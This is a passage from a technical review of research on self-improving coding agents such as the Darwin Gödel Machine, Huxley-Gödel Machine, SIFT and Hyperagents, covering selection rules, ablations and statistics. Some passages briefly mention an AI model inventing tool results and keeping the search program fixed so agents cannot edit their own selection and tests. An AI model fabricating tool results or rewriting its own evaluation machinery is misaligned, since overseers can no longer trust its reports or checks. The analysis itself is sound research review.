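B is the most likely parent, even though C has the best score, because C already has four working children. If C had ten, its weight would fall to 0.045, slightly below that of the much weaker A. Every agent has some chance of being chosen unless it solves every task. A new agent that scores 50% starts with about ten times the weight of a childless agent at 20%, so the search quickly favors successful new agents but can still branch from the others.

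Broken children don't count toward n. A parent whose edits always fail therefore keeps its full weight, and the program may waste many attempts on it.

### From a failed task to an edit

After choosing a parent, the program chooses what the edit should address. On Polyglot, it always draws one of the tasks that the parent failed. On SWE-bench, it sometimes uses a goal that the designers wrote instead. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, describes the procedure, which checks these options in order:

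1. If at least 10% of the parent's attempts ended without any change to the code, the program picks the goal "solve empty patches" with probability 25%.
2. Otherwise, it picks "solve stochasticity" with probability 25%. Stochasticity here means that the model's answers vary from one attempt to the next.
3. Otherwise, if the parent ran out of room in the model's context window on a failed task, it picks "solve context length" with probability 25%.
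4. Otherwise, it draws a failed task at random.

Only 42% (0.75³) of edits start from a failed task when the parent has both of the problems in steps 1 and 3, compared with 75% when it has neither.

The search therefore had more human guidance than one based only on the system's own failures. Three of the six edits that led to the best SWE-bench agent address these problems: one retries after an empty patch, one summarizes an overlong conversation, and one chooses among several attempts. However, o1 could have suggested the same edits without the goals, after reading about a failed task.

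When the program draws a failed task, o1 bases its issue report on the agent's code, the log, the original issue, the agent's patch, the test results and the official tests. The agent never sees the official tests while working on the task. o1's prompt also includes some design advice from people, such as to make tools general and not to force the model to use a particular tool.

Showing o1 the official tests could let answers leak into the agent's code. To reduce this risk, Zhang and colleagues prompt o1 to propose an improvement that would help with any repository, and they show only o1's report to the coding agent that makes the edit. They also checked the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of memorized solutions.

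Rong He tested whether the edits were aimed at the failures that prompted them. If they were, a new agent should solve the task that o1 had read about more often than the other tasks its parent had failed. Across 145 edits from six runs, the new agents solved that task 12 times (8.3%), compared with a rate of 11.6% for the other failed tasks. About 16 successes would be expected if the choice of task made no difference.

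The diagnoses could still be useful, because an edit that helps equally with every failed task would produce the same result, and o1 had instructions to propose general improvements. Early in the SWE-bench run, three different failures led to the same proposal, to let the agent change a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. Almost any failure could have prompted that idea. In the three SWE-bench runs that Rong He examined, edits with a human-written goal raised the score by an average of 0.34 points, and the others raised it by 0.33.

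### Testing, and what the agent cannot change

Testing in stages saves a lot of money. Running an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about $350, which works out to about $58 for the first 10 tasks and $1,170 for all 200. A broken agent is tested only on the first 10, and few agents reach the last stage.

The disadvantage is that some scores are less reliable than others. Most Polyglot agents attempted only the first 10 tasks, where a single lucky success adds 10 percentage points. Solving five of the ten tasks instead of four raises an agent's s from 0.27 to 0.5, which nearly doubles its weight.

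In the code that Zhang and colleagues released, a separate program runs the search, so the agent can't change the selection formula, the test stages or the designers' goals. The researchers kept this program fixed because of their limited budget. They note that a coding agent could edit it in principle, but that finding the same improvements might then take exponentially more computation.

### When the gains came

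The paper prints the six edits that turned the starting agent into the best SWE-bench agent. The best SWE-bench agent is therefore in generation 6, although the run made 80 attempts. The best Polyglot agent is in generation 4.

The third of the six edits produced agent 24, which scored 40.5%. If the agents are numbered in order of creation, the search had gained 20.5 of its 30 percentage points by iteration 24, and the other 9.5 took three more edits and up to 56 more iterations. Many later agents descended from agent 24.

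Agent 6 was similarly meant to allow small changes to files, but it scored only 23.3%. Zhang and colleagues compare the two agents to show how much the details of an edit matter. The comparison is imperfect because agent 6 modified the original file tool, while agent 24 modified one that could already display part of a file.

Two agents in the winning lineage, from iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, so SICA's rule would have excluded them from further editing. They may not have been worse, since a score from 60 tasks easily varies by several points. That variation is also a reason not to abandon an agent after one low score.

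The best agent descends from the agent at the second dip, made at iteration 56, so the search set its record score during the last 24 iterations. It may have been improving right up to the end, or it may have set the record shortly after iteration 56 and then stalled for about 20 iterations.

On Polyglot, the best score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%, or from 7 to 19 of the 50 tasks used in the search. Zhang and colleagues ran this search three times, and the best scores averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Since each task is worth 2 points, only scores of 38%, 42% and 42% fit those figures, so the run with the published curve was apparently the weakest.

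### Comparison with agents that people designed

On SWE-bench, the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent solved about two fewer tasks than OpenHands, which scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks with the same model. Some closed-source agents scored higher.

On Polyglot, the starting agent scored below Aider, but the best discovered agent scored far above it. This is the more impressive of the two results because Aider's developers had long tested their program against Polyglot.

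Both comparisons slightly favor the Darwin Gödel Machine, because the search chose the best agent partly by its scores on the same tasks. As with SICA, the search on SWE-bench mostly caught up with what a good simple scaffold, such as Anthropic's two-tool agent, could already do.

### Removing one component at a time

Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three variants:

- **Fixed editor:** the starting agent edits every later agent. The archive and the selection formula stay the same.
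- **Greedy choice:** the program always edits the agent with the best score, as SICA does.
- **No archive:** the program always edits the latest working agent, whatever its score.

| Version | Best SWE-bench score (%) | Best Polyglot score (%) | Working children on SWE-bench (%) | Cost on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 | – | – |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 | 51.3 | $22,000 |
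| Greedy choice | 39.7 | 30.0 | not reported | not reported |
| Fixed editor | 39.0 | 28.0 | 32.5 | $10,000 |
| No archive | 23.0 | 14.0 | 32.5 | $10,000 |

Without an archive, the agent gained 3 points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot. This variant also stops selecting by score, so each working edit replaces its parent even if it makes the agent worse, and the next edit starts from there. About 26 working edits in a row brought almost no progress, which suggests that the average edit has very little effect. According to Rong He, a true average gain of more than about half a point per edit would be hard to reconcile with that run.

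The greedy version made about two thirds of the full system's gain on each benchmark. Most of the benefit therefore came from building on good agents, and the freedom to branch from weaker ones may have added the rest. However, the full system's lead of 10.3 points on SWE-bench and 8 points on Polyglot (only four tasks) comes from comparing single runs.

Unequal costs also complicate the comparison. All the variants ran for 80 iterations, but the full system cost more than twice as much as either of the variants with a published cost, probably because it produced more working agents, which then went through longer tests. At $350 each, tests of 26 working agents come to about $9,100, close to the total cost of a fixed-editor run.

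For $22,000, the fixed-editor version could have made about 175 attempts instead of 80. It probably would not have improved in proportion, because its gains leveled off early. But nobody has compared the versions at equal cost, and someone with a fixed budget would need that comparison.

### Does self-improvement feed on itself?

*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, claims that the system learns faster because it can modify its own code. The evidence for this, and for the key assumption that better coding agents make better edits to themselves, is the comparison with the fixed editor, which scored 11 points lower on SWE-bench and 10 points lower on Polyglot.

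This comparison with a fixed editor is the control that the studies of STOP and Gödel Agent lacked, but it rests on few runs. On SWE-bench, the full system and the fixed editor have one run each. On Polyglot, all three runs of the full system scored at least 10 points above the one fixed-editor run. That makes chance a less likely explanation for the difference, although three runs give only a rough idea of how much the results vary.

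Rong He used the released logs to test whether better agents make better edits, in which case the gain from an edit should grow with the parent's score. In the SWE-bench run of the full system, the estimated trend was slightly negative, though not clearly different from zero. The analysis measured the parent's quality and the gain on different tasks, because a lucky parent score would otherwise make the gain look smaller. The average gain also shrank as the run went on.

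The edits themselves were only slightly better on average than the fixed editor's:

| SWE-bench run | Average change in score per working edit (points) | Standard deviation | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | +1.1 | 7.2 | 39 |
| Fixed editor | −0.7 | 6.9 | 24 |
| No archive | +0.1 | 3.3 | 25 |

The 1.8-point difference between the first two rows is about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. A typical edit by the full system fixed about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6 others.

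The two versions differed clearly in how often an edit produced a working agent. In the SWE-bench run, the share rose from 43% in the first half to 55% in the second with self-editing, but fell from 42% to 23% with the fixed editor. On Polyglot, the overall share was 75% with self-editing and 23% with the fixed editor.

The same pattern appears when parents with different scores are compared across both benchmarks. For every 10 points higher a parent scored, the odds of turning it into a working agent fell by about 60% with the fixed editor and rose by about 30% with self-editing. Chance would not plausibly explain a difference this large if the 322 attempts were independent, but they are not fully independent because attempts within a run share ancestors.

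The full system kept its ability to edit an increasingly complicated program, while the fixed editor gradually lost it, possibly because the starting agent can change a file only by rewriting all of it, which becomes riskier as files grow. Later agents had a better file tool. This benefit of self-modification is real but limited, since a system that starts with 43% working children can produce at most 2.3 times as many per attempt, even if every edit works.

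### How selection alone could produce the curve

A score can rise by 30 points even if edits have no effect on average, because their individual effects vary widely and the selection formula favors agents that happen to improve. Those agents' children keep most of the advantage. When one agent scores 10 points higher than another, its children score about 6.5 points higher on average.

Part of the measured variation is noise. To estimate how much, Rong He assumed that the edits in the no-archive run had no real effect, so that their standard deviation of 3.3 points came entirely from retesting. Removing the same amount of noise from the full system's edits leaves a real standard deviation of

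√(7.2² − 3.3²) ≈ 6.4 points.

The best agent's six edits gained an average of 5 points each, less than one standard deviation. A search that tests dozens of edits and can build on the best ones does not need exceptional luck to find such a sequence.

Rong He then simulated each SWE-bench run 2,000 times, using edits with an average effect of zero. Each simulation used the real selection rules and that run's noise, variation and share of working children.

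| SWE-bench run | Best score observed (%) | Median in the simulations (%) | Middle 90% of the simulations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50 | 51 | 37–65 |
| Fixed editor | 39 | 44 | 31–59 |
| No archive | 23 | 24 | 23–27 |

All three observed scores fall within the simulated ranges, so selection among edits that bring no benefit on average is enough to explain the curves. Other explanations could fit them too, and the match is not independent confirmation, because the simulation took its settings from the same runs.

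The ranges also show that a single pair of runs can prove little. In the simulations, the full system's median is 7 points above the fixed editor's, even though its edits are no better on average. But the ranges overlap so much that repeating the experiment could easily reverse the order. Repeating the two SWE-bench runs, ideally several times, would be expensive but more informative than adding another benchmark.

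A cheaper and more direct test would give the starting agent and the best discovered agent the same program to edit, with the same suggestions from o1, and compare the results over many attempts. If self-improvement makes an agent better at making further improvements, the discovered agent's edits should raise the score more than the starting agent's, and not only because they break the program less often.

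### Longer runs

Sakana AI says the system improves further with more computing power. The published curves support this only for the first 80 iterations. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would keep improving and eventually overtake the best closed-source agents. They expect further progress to require more efficient use of computation and models that reason better. In their paper's one longer run, of 150 iterations, they tried to stop the model from inventing tool results, so it provides no evidence about coding scores.

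The simulations also cannot predict when useful edits would run out, because they assume that such edits remain as common at a score of 50% as at 20%. Another 80 iterations on SWE-bench would take about two weeks and probably cost more than the $22,000 spent on the first 80, because the better agents generally use more computation per task.

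## Choosing which version to edit next, and what it learns from the others

The Darwin Gödel Machine favors high-scoring agents as parents, assuming that good agents tend to have good descendants. Wang and colleagues found that an agent's own score poorly predicts how well its descendants will do, so their Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by its descendants' results as well as its own. Group-Evolving Agents and the Mendel Gödel Machine give the editing model more to learn from, including the records of other agents. SIFT adds a model that compares agents by reading their code.

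### Does a good agent have good descendants?

After each search finished, Wang and colleagues compared every agent's score with the best score among its descendants. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. The weighted figures count agents more heavily when more test results support the prediction.

| Predictor of the best descendant's score | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
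|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score, in SICA's search | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Own score, in the Darwin Gödel Machine's search | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Other descendants' results, in the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

A correlation of 0.44 means that agents' own scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in their best descendants' scores. For the last row, Wang and colleagues left out the agent's own results and the whole branch containing its best descendant, so that the prediction wouldn't be based partly on the result it was meant to predict.

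These correlations are weak partly because the scores are noisy. A score on 60 tasks is uncertain by more than 10 points, and random error lowers a correlation, so an agent's true ability may predict its descendants' performance better than its measured score does. The last row also uses evidence that appears only late in a search. A new agent has no descendants, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine initially has no more information about it than the other systems would. Each row comes from a different search, so the differences between rows may not be due to the predictors alone.

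### Judging an agent by its clade

In biology, a clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants. Wang and colleagues took the idea from the biologist Julian Huxley and defined an agent's clade metaproductivity (CMP) as the score that the best member of its clade can be expected to reach:

CMP(a) = expected value of the highest U(a′) among all agents a′ in the clade of a when the search ends

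Here U is the share of tasks that an agent solves. The true value depends on edits that the system has not made yet, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it from all the tests in the clade so far:

estimated CMP(a) = tasks solved by the clade / tasks attempted by the clade

Suppose two agents have the following results:

| Agent | Own results | Descendants' results | Clade total | Own score | Estimated CMP |
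|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 10 | 12 of 40 | 18 of 50 | 60% | 36% |
| B | 4 of 10 | 21 of 40 | 25 of 50 | 40% | 50% |

SICA would prefer A. The Darwin Gödel Machine would pick A 73% of the time if both had equally many working children. The Huxley-Gödel Machine usually picks B, using a method called Thompson sampling. For each agent, it draws a random number from a distribution of plausible success rates, then edits the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is

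Beta(τ × (1 + clade successes), τ × (1 + clade failures)),

where τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget. At the start τ is 1, so A's draw comes from Beta(19, 33), which averages 37%, and B's from Beta(26, 26), which averages 50%. Both draws typically vary by about 7 points, and B wins about 92% of the time. Once half the budget is gone, τ is 2, the distributions are narrower, and B wins about 98% of the time. An agent whose clade has few results has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets a high draw and a chance to prove itself.

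The estimate is an average, although CMP concerns the best member of the clade. A clade with one excellent agent and nine poor ones could therefore look worse than it is. The system partly corrects for this by testing promising agents more often, which gives them more weight in the average.

### Editing and testing as separate steps

SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine test each new agent on a whole batch of tasks right after creating it. The Huxley-Gödel Machine decides at every step whether to make another agent or to run one more test:

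1. If the number of agents is no greater than (tests so far)^0.6, it picks a parent by its clade's results and edits it.
2. Otherwise, it picks an agent by Thompson sampling on that agent's own results, and tests it on a single task.
3. It adds the result to the totals of the agent and all its ancestors.

This rule produces about 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800. With 800 tests, a system that gives every agent all 60 tasks can test only 13 agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine can try about four times as many edits because it soon stops testing agents that keep failing.

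At the end, it picks the agent with the highest pessimistic estimate, which is a low percentile of the agent's plausible success rates. At the 1st percentile, an agent that solved 3 of 3 tasks gets about 32%, while one that solved 40 of 60 gets about 52%, so a few lucky successes aren't enough for an agent to be picked.

The drawback is that agents face different tasks. Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026) object in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* that an agent can score well just because it got easy tasks. Running many tests at once makes this worse, since easy tasks tend to finish first. Wang and colleagues saw many agents succeed on their first ten tasks, after which their scores dropped quickly. The bias had almost disappeared after 50 tests.

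### What the theorem proves

Wang and colleagues also prove that anyone who knew the true CMP of every agent could reproduce the decisions of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. They assume that:

- only the final agent's score matters;
- an agent's chance of solving a task doesn't depend on when it tries or what happened before;
- the machine knows the utility function and its finite budget;
- searching for proofs costs nothing, and each self-modification costs exactly one unit of budget.

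In this simplified setting, the machine has a current agent and one proposed child, and must choose which to keep. It can't return to earlier agents, so the value of keeping either one is the expected score of the final agent it leads to. That value is the agent's CMP here, so keeping the agent with the higher CMP is optimal.

The theorem doesn't show that the Huxley-Gödel Machine comes close to this ideal. It assumes the true CMP is known, while the system has only an average of past test results, and no bound relates that average to the true CMP. Most of the difficulty lies in predicting what future edits will achieve, which the theorem takes as given.

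### Results with equal numbers of tests

Wang and colleagues ran all three systems under the conditions described earlier for their SICA runs, with the same starting agent and up to 800 tests. They used GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini on SWE-bench Verified. On Polyglot, the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder wrote the edits and the 30-billion-parameter version solved the tasks.

| System | SWE-bench (%) | Tasks solved, of 60 | CPU hours | Polyglot (%) | CPU hours |
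|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0 | 24 | – | 20.3 | – |
| SICA | 50.0 | 30 | did not finish | 25.4 | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3 | 32 | 1,231 | 27.1 | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7 | 34 | 517 | 30.5 | 347 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine solved two more SWE-bench tasks than the Darwin Gödel Machine. It also solved two more Polyglot tasks, assuming a set of 59 tasks, which fits the percentages. With one run per system, these differences could easily be luck.

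The saving in computing time is much larger, at 2.4 times on SWE-bench and 6.9 times on Polyglot. The test budget was the same, so much of the saving probably comes from running edits and tests in parallel, which keeps processors busy while the slowest task finishes. An older selection rule could benefit from this too. Wang and colleagues did not test a version that keeps the parallel steps but selects parents by their own scores, so the value of the clade estimate is unknown.

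A longer run used all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and 8,000 tests, enough for about 220 agents. The starting agent had only a shell. With GPT-5 mini, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%, and the final agent also worked well with the larger GPT-5. Wang and colleagues report only the starting and final scores, so it is unclear when progress slowed. Even after this long search, the final score was within a few points of those of two very simple scaffolds using the same model, mini-SWE-agent (59.8%) and Live-SWE-agent (63.0%).

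### Sharing experience within a group

In all the tree searches so far, an agent can inherit a useful tool only from its own ancestors, so it has to reinvent anything better that another branch has developed. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction by editing agents in groups of two.

The system picks the two agents with the highest values of

score × √novelty.

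Novelty measures how much the set of tasks an agent solves differs from the sets solved by the four agents most similar to it. An agent with a score of 0.5 and a novelty of 0.04 gets a combined value of 0.10, while one with a score of 0.4 and a novelty of 0.09 gets 0.12. The lower-scoring agent is edited first because the tasks it solves differ more from those solved by similar agents.

Each parent contributes its past code changes and a failed attempt at a task, along with the attempt's log and test result. OpenAI's o1 reads all of this and suggests improvements for each parent. Each parent then edits its own code, so the two new agents can share ideas but still have different programs.

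Weng and colleagues compared this with their own version of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Both methods produced 60 agents on SWE-bench Verified and 40 on Polyglot. The group method used 30 iterations on SWE-bench Verified and 20 on Polyglot, while the single-agent method used 60 and 40.

| Benchmark | Starting score (%) | Darwin Gödel Machine (%) | Group-Evolving Agents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 20.0 | 56.7 | 71.0 |
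| Polyglot | 38.2 | 68.3 | 88.3 |

To save money, both methods started with Claude Haiku 4.5 and switched to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the last third of the SWE-bench run and the second half of the Polyglot run, so these curves do not show what a frozen model can do. Weng and colleagues report that the group method improved faster in the middle and late stages, and suggest that it had more ideas to combine by then. The switch to Sonnet probably explains part of the faster improvement.

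Both methods switched models on the same schedule, so the switch alone doesn't explain the gap between them. But the two SWE-bench scores seem to come from different task sets. The 71.0% matches 355 of 500 tasks but no whole number out of 60, and the 56.7% matches 34 of 60 but no whole number out of 500. The final 71.0% is also close to the 70.6% that mini-SWE-agent achieves with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

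The edits behind the best SWE-bench agent show diminishing returns. The first four gained 10, 10, 22 and 10 points, while the last three, all improvements to the editing tools, gained 1, 5 and 2. (These add up to 60 points instead of 51, so they probably come from a smaller set of tasks.)

There is some direct evidence that sharing spread useful ideas. Of the nine important tools that Weng and colleagues identified in the searches, the group method's best agent had eight and the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent had five. The other four had also appeared in the Darwin Gödel Machine's search, but in separate branches. The group method's best agent also drew on 17 earlier agents, compared with 9 for its counterpart, though some increase is inevitable when every edit uses the records of two parents.

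Sharing also helped with repairs. When the researchers deliberately put bugs in an agent's code, the group method fixed them in 1.4 iterations on average, compared with 5 for an agent working alone. In the group method, the damaged agent could learn from a healthy one from the same original group.

### Learning from several tasks and other lineages

*Mendel Gödel Machine* describes a system that keeps the Huxley-Gödel Machine's rules for choosing what to edit and test, but changes the evidence for each edit. It has three kinds of edit:

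- **Clonal mutation** uses one task that the agent failed, as earlier systems do.
- **Reaction-norm mutation** compares the agent's attempts at several tasks to find a recurring weakness. In biology, a reaction norm describes how the same genes produce different results in different environments.
- **Cross-lineage hybridization** compares two agents' attempts at the same task. If only one succeeded, the other edits its own code to adopt whatever made the difference.

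When all three are possible, the system chooses clonal mutation 10% of the time and each of the other two 45% of the time. The extra comparisons reuse existing logs and need no further tests.

In one Polyglot run, two early agents failed a JavaScript exercise about chess queens. A descendant of one of them learned to treat tests as strict specifications, down to the exact error messages, and solved it. One of that agent's descendants then served as the example for an agent in another lineage, and that agent's child also solved the exercise.

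#### The additive model

The developers use a simple model to explain why comparisons should help. An agent has L features, each either right or wrong, and its distance d from a perfect agent is the number of wrong ones. Each task depends on k features, and the agent solves it only if all k are right. For random features, the chance of success is approximately

((L − d)/L)^k.

With L = 100 and k = 5, the values in their simulation, an agent with 40 wrong features solves about 8% of tasks, one with 20 solves 33%, and one with 10 solves 59%.

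An edit succeeds if the editor picks a feature that is really wrong and manages to fix it, which happens with probability s once it has picked one. Suppose a failed task involves one wrong feature. From that failure alone, the editor has five suspects, so its chance of success is s/5. If a second task failed because of the same feature, only features that both tasks need remain under suspicion. On average there are

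1 + (k − 1)²/(L − 1) = 1 + 16/99 ≈ 1.16

of them, which raises the chance of success to at least 0.86s, more than four times as high.

Comparing an agent with a successful one can also rule out some features as the cause of its failure. If c of the k features are wrong and h correct ones have not been ruled out, the chance of a successful edit rises from s × c/k to s × c/(c + h).

The proof shows only that a single edit is more likely to fix something, although the developers describe it as a proof of faster convergence. It also assumes that the comparisons are informative, meaning that the two failures share a cause or the successful agent helps rule out at least one feature that didn't cause the failure. Two unrelated failures could lead the editor to look for a common cause that doesn't exist.

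The evidence on convergence comes from simulations, with 100 runs per setting. The developers set the advantage of comparative edits by hand, making them between 1 and 2 times as likely to fix a fault as clonal mutation. The Mendel Gödel Machine performed like the Huxley-Gödel Machine when comparative edits had no advantage, but any advantage brought it closer to the perfect agent in less time. This mostly confirms that better edits produce a better search. Experiments are needed to show whether language models actually make better edits from comparisons.

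#### Experiments

The experiments used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open-weight model, with 200 tests and 24 edits per run. A dash means the developers did not run that version.

| Version | SWE-bench, 60 tasks (%) | Polyglot subset (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 68.3 | 50.8 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 73.3 | 77.9 |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | 78.3 | 93.2 |
| Without reaction-norm mutation | – | 79.7 |
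| Without cross-lineage hybridization | – | 74.6 |

The lead over the Huxley-Gödel Machine is three tasks on SWE-bench. The lead on Polyglot is much larger, at 15 points, and the best agent did equally well on the full Polyglot benchmark, solving 210 of 225 tasks.

The ablations make this lead harder to explain. With only one of the two new kinds of edit, the system scored 79.7% or 74.6%, depending on which it used. Those scores are about the same as that of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which has neither. Either the two kinds of edit help only when used together, or the full system had a lucky run. More runs could settle this, but the developers say repeating the search is expensive.

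The small number of tests also makes the final choice uncertain. With 200 tests for about 24 agents, each agent gets about eight on average. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's chosen Polyglot agent had been tested on 14 tasks, so the search may have contained a better one. In the Mendel Gödel Machine's run, the chosen agent, number 16, had solved 91% of 35 tasks. Two later agents, 20 and 23, had solved every task they tried, but they had tried only 15 and 4. The search may therefore still have been improving when it stopped.

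More evidence may also be of little use to a model that can't interpret it. Qwen3-Coder-Next is a larger model that is better at coding than at general reasoning. Its SWE-bench score rose from 33.3% to 40.0% with the Huxley-Gödel Machine and to 41.7% with the Mendel Gödel Machine, which solved one more task.

### A judge that reads the code

Testing an agent takes much longer than editing it, so SIFT, a system built by Fu and colleagues, uses a language model as a quicker judge. The judge compares each new agent with up to ten strong earlier ones. For each pair, it reads both agents' complete code, without seeing any benchmark tasks or results, and predicts which will perform better.

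To combine these verdicts into a ranking, SIFT gives each agent i a strength θᵢ such that

probability that i beats j = θᵢ/(θᵢ + θⱼ).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors who haven't all played one another. SIFT then chooses parents with probabilities proportional to

e^−(judge rank + score rank) / (1 + times already chosen),

where the best rank is 0. An agent that is first in both rankings but has already been a parent five times gets a weight of 1/6, or 0.17. One that is second in both and has never been a parent gets 0.14. An agent still waiting for its test results temporarily uses its parent's score, so SIFT can edit it without waiting.

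Ten comparisons with GPT-5.4 as the judge cost about $0.44, while testing an agent on 50 Polyglot tasks with o3-mini cost $6. Fu and colleagues later found a rank correlation of 0.68 between a Qwen judge's rankings and actual Polyglot scores. The correlation fell to 0.40 when the judge saw only the original program and the list of changes.

With Qwen3-Coder models in all roles, the best score on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search rose from 16% to 38% in 30 iterations, and the archive's average score rose steadily. On the full benchmark, the score rose from 20.0% to 31.1%, at a cost of $34. Fu and colleagues compare this with 30.5% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine, but that score seems to come from the smaller set of 59 tasks, so the 0.6-point lead is weak evidence that their method is better.

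The tests with o3-mini are more informative. GPT-5 mini wrote the edits, and GPT-5.4 was the judge. SIFT rose from 14.2% on the full benchmark to 35.1% within 30 iterations, and three repeat runs ended between 32.0% and 35.6%. Without the judge, it reached 29.8%. The original Darwin Gödel Machine took 80 iterations to reach 30.7%, though with a different editing model. Since SIFT got almost as far without its judge in fewer than half as many iterations, the judge can't be the main reason it needed fewer iterations.

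Fu and colleagues also ran SIFT on the 60 SWE-bench tasks, with the same starting score of 40.0% and the same limit of 800 tests as Wang and colleagues. GPT-5 wrote the edits and GPT-5 mini solved the tasks. They then retested the top two agents from a search with the judge and from one without it:

| Agent | Score during the search (%) | Three repeat tests (%) | Average of repeats (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
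| Judge's first choice | 53.3 | 46.7, 48.3, 53.3 | 49.4 |
| Judge's second choice | 55.0 | 48.3, 56.7, 55.0 | 53.3 |
| Highest score without judge | 51.7 | 38.3, 45.0, 43.3 | 42.2 |
| Second choice without judge | 48.3 | 50.0, 51.7, 51.7 | 51.1 |

The highest-scoring agent from the search without a judge scored almost 10 points lower on average when rerun on the same tasks, close to the starting agent's score. Its four scores span 13 points.

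A judge that reads an agent's code can catch problems that its test score doesn't show. In the SIFT search on Terminal-Bench, the judge noticed that the highest-scoring agent's new component for checking its own answers was switched off by default. In repeated tests on the full benchmark, that agent solved 28.1% of the tasks, slightly fewer than the starting agent's 29.2%, while the judge's top choice solved 36.7%.

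### A higher level, or the same level sooner?

Better selection saves time. Over five runs, Fu and colleagues found that most of SIFT's speed came from running edits and tests in parallel. Editing promising agents before their tests finished saved some more time.

The evidence for higher final scores is weaker. On SWE-bench, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's lead of 3.3 points over the Darwin Gödel Machine is much smaller than the 13-point range that Fu and colleagues found for a single agent on the same number of tasks. The larger leads of Group-Evolving Agents and the Mendel Gödel Machine come from single runs. SIFT's judge has the best support, since all four o3-mini runs with GPT-5.4 as the judge beat the one run without a judge. But GPT-5.4 is a much stronger model than o3-mini, so part of the gain may come from its knowledge of good agent design. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, the score was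 31.6%, only 1.8 points higher than without a judge.

All these comparisons stop after a fixed number of tests or agents. A method that improves faster will be ahead at that point even if a slower one would eventually reach the same score. To find out whether one method reaches a higher final score or only improves faster, researchers would have to run both until neither had improved for a long time, repeat the runs, and retest the best agents on new tasks.

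## Changing the procedure that proposes and judges the edits

In most of the searches so far, the agents changed but the procedure for producing and judging edits did not. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, usually asks o1 for one general improvement to the agent's coding ability. A fixed request could cause a plateau by itself. If twenty different edits would each help an agent, but the request leads the model to suggest only twelve of them, scores will stop rising after the twelfth, however long the run continues, although the base model could have benefited from the other eight. A fixed test can also stall a search, because once the best agents solve nearly every task, their scores no longer show which is better.

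Adding another agent to improve the procedure leaves the same problem, since that agent's own procedure would be fixed. Gödel Agent avoided this by making its own procedure editable, but its experiments didn't measure how much that helped. Several systems from 2026 also allow some changes to the procedure, and some of the studies measure how much this helps.

### Higher scores and faster improvement

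Neither rising scores nor how fast they rise shows whether the procedure is getting better at finding edits. Suppose a procedure raises the score from 20% to 40% in ten iterations, and a revised version raises it from 40% to 50% in the next ten. The gain has halved, but the revised procedure may still be better because the remaining tasks are harder. Chen and colleagues proposed a fair test, which gives both versions the same starting point and budget. Of the 2026 studies covered here, only *Hyperagents* includes such a test.

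### Hyperagents

A hyperagent combines a task agent and a meta agent in a single editable program. *Hyperagents* builds this design into the Darwin Gödel Machine. One iteration goes as follows.

1. The system picks a parent from the archive with almost the same formula as before. The score at which the formula is most sensitive is now the average of the three best scores instead of 50%, so it moves up as the archive improves.
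2. The parent's meta agent receives the location of the code and of earlier test results, along with the number of iterations left. Its initial instruction is simply to modify any part of the codebase.
3. The meta agent edits the program, which may include its own instructions. The new version of the meta agent takes over whenever the child becomes a parent.
4. The system tests the child and adds it to the archive if it runs.

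The base models, tasks, scoring and choice of parents stay fixed.

The Polyglot experiment used the same models and number of iterations (80) as the original study. The hyperagents' median score over five runs rose from 14.0% to 34.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, while the original system reached 38.0% in its published run. On the full benchmark, the hyperagents gained 18.3 points and the original system gained 16.5, from different starting scores. In programming, the editable procedure therefore did about as well as instructions that people had written specifically for coding agents.

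The advantage appeared outside programming. In runs of 100 iterations, the system worked on paper review and robotics tasks at once. In paper review, the agent predicted whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper. In robotics, it wrote a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behavior during training. The robot had to walk in the search task and raise its body as high as possible in the final test. The table gives median test scores over five runs.

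| System | Paper review (% correct) | Robotics score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 71.0 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, initial meta agent makes every edit | 0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0 | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0 | 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, instructions adapted by hand | 59.0 | 0.348 |

The 71-point gain in paper review overstates how much the agent's judgment improved, because the starting agent scored zero for answering in the wrong format. One later version accepted 99% of the papers and was right 49% of the time, so about half of the papers must have been accepted in reality. Random guesses in the right format would therefore score about 50%, which means only about 20 of the 71 points reflect better judgment.

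The comparison with a frozen meta agent is much stronger evidence than the Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed-editor ablation on SWE-bench, because it used five runs per version instead of one and found statistically significant differences in both domains. But the initial meta agent was very weak. One improvement it made to itself was code to summarize earlier test results before it proposed an edit, a step that a person could easily have requested in the first prompt. The lead over the system with hand-adapted instructions was not significant in either domain.

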